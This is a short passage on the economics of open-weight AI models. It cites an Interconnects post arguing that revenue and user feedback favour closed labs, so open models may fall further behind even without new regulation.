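The lag could grow without any new rules. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since training better models takes revenue. It also expects closed labs to widen their lead in at least one technical area, possibly by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer that releases its weights loses some of that revenue and feedback to other companies that host the model.
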